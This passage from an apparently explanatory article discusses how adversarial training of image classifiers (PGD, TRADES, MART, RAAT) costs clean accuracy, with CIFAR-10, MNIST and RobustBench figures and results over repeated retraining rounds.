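When p is 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy can be at most 76% accurate. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and a classifier that reaches 99% must get at least four fifths of those right, which it can do only by using the weak features. The attack changes the weak features in the other 95% of cases to contradict the strong one, so that these cases look exactly like the 5%. The classifier then follows the weak features there too, and gets at least four fifths of those cases wrong.

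Stutz and colleagues object that such an attack changes the true label. In the model, an attacked input from class +1 looks like an ordinary input from class −1, whereas an altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. The theorem therefore does not prove that robust and accurate image classifiers are impossible. Tsipras and colleagues accept that such classifiers may exist for real datasets, but point out that current networks may depend on fragile patterns that people ignore. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists this among the main explanations for the loss of accuracy.

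Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when they used the full datasets. This is another reason to doubt that attack images alone explain Hamm and Mehra's MNIST gain.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that adversarial training acts as a regulariser and stops a network from fitting its training images too closely. That helps when the network would otherwise memorise a small dataset, but hurts when it already fits a large one poorly. Adversarial training does not always help with small datasets, however. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022), adversarial training on small subsets of CIFAR-10 gave a higher error under attack than ordinary training did, where the attack masked a 2-by-2 square of pixels.

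### The cost of strong PGD training

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on the same CIFAR-10 classifiers, using the usual budget of 8/255. MART is a variant of PGD training that weights misclassified images more heavily. The first row comes from Bunzel's reference figures for the same designs, so comparisons with the other rows are approximate.

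| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.02% | – | 96.0% | – |
| PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 82.78% | 50.89% |
| RAAT (new method) | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

PGD training lowered the smaller network's accuracy on clean images by about ten points and the larger one's by about eight and a half. Thakur and colleagues' retraining reduced clean accuracy by almost nothing, but a new white-box attack could still easily fool their classifiers.

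Some of the accuracy lost in retraining brings no gain in robustness. MART's clean accuracy was about five points below that of plain PGD training, and it was no more accurate under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the unnecessary loss to images near the boundary between two classes, where a tenth of the allowed perturbation is enough to change the predicted class. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly changed robustness and could improve clean accuracy, but weakening it on the other images made the classifier much less robust. RAAT uses a smaller perturbation near the boundary and adds a term that encourages outputs to change smoothly between images. It improved both clean accuracy and robustness over PGD training, but only by about a point.

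The larger network also did better on both measures, which suggests that limited capacity explains part of the loss of accuracy. A network has to fit a more complicated boundary to give the same label to everything close to each image. Kurakin and colleagues found weak evidence of this on ImageNet, where single-step adversarial training lowered accuracy by 0.8 points (78.4% to 77.6%) in their standard network and by 0.6 points in a deeper one. Those losses were small, but the training gave almost no protection against iterative attacks.

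Bunzel compared classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary classifiers of the same design. Where the designs matched exactly, the RobustBench classifiers were less accurate on ordinary images by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier was 93.6% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier of any design. The same comparison on CIFAR-100 gives 75.1% and 96.1%, so the small gap on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, does not mean that the problem is nearly solved.

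### Does the loss grow with more rounds?

Hamm and Mehra report that error on ordinary images did not grow over 80 rounds of retraining on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it fell at first from its pre-retraining level of 22.2%, then rose.

| Budget (−1 to 1 scale) | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21.5% | 20.6% | 21.0% |
| 0.06 | 21.5% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| 0.07 | 21.4% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
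| 0.08 | 21.3% | 20.4% | 22.6% |

After round 2, error on ordinary images rose more at larger budgets, and at 0.08 the rise cancelled the early gain. The differences are small and come from single runs, so at most they suggest that repeated retraining slowly reduces accuracy.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Sihui Dai and colleagues also report clean accuracy at every stage, but each stage introduces a different kind of attack. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had a clean accuracy of 91.17% after initial training on Euclidean attacks. The table compares fine-tuning on only the newest attack with fine-tuning on the worst known attack for each image, both without the extra penalty.

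| Stage | Newest attack only | Worst known attack |
|---|---|---|
| After adding StAdv | 80.89% | 83.73% |
| After adding the pixel-budget attack | 87.99% | 83.16% |
| After adding ReColor | 90.41% | 83.64% |

Accuracy on ordinary images recovered when the classifier trained only on the newest attack, but by the end the classifier had lost nearly all its resistance to StAdv. Accuracy stayed near 83.5% when it kept training on every known attack. The drop in accuracy depended on which attacks the classifier still resisted, and did not build up with each stage of retraining.

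A generator could cause a different kind of loss if the defender stores its images, but neither experiment used one. In the example with the 8s, four more rounds with the same flaw would bring the mislabelled images to 6,000, as many as there are real 8s. The unchecked images that Dunn and colleagues' defender stored could have built up in the same way. Measuring clean accuracy after every round would reveal such a loss.
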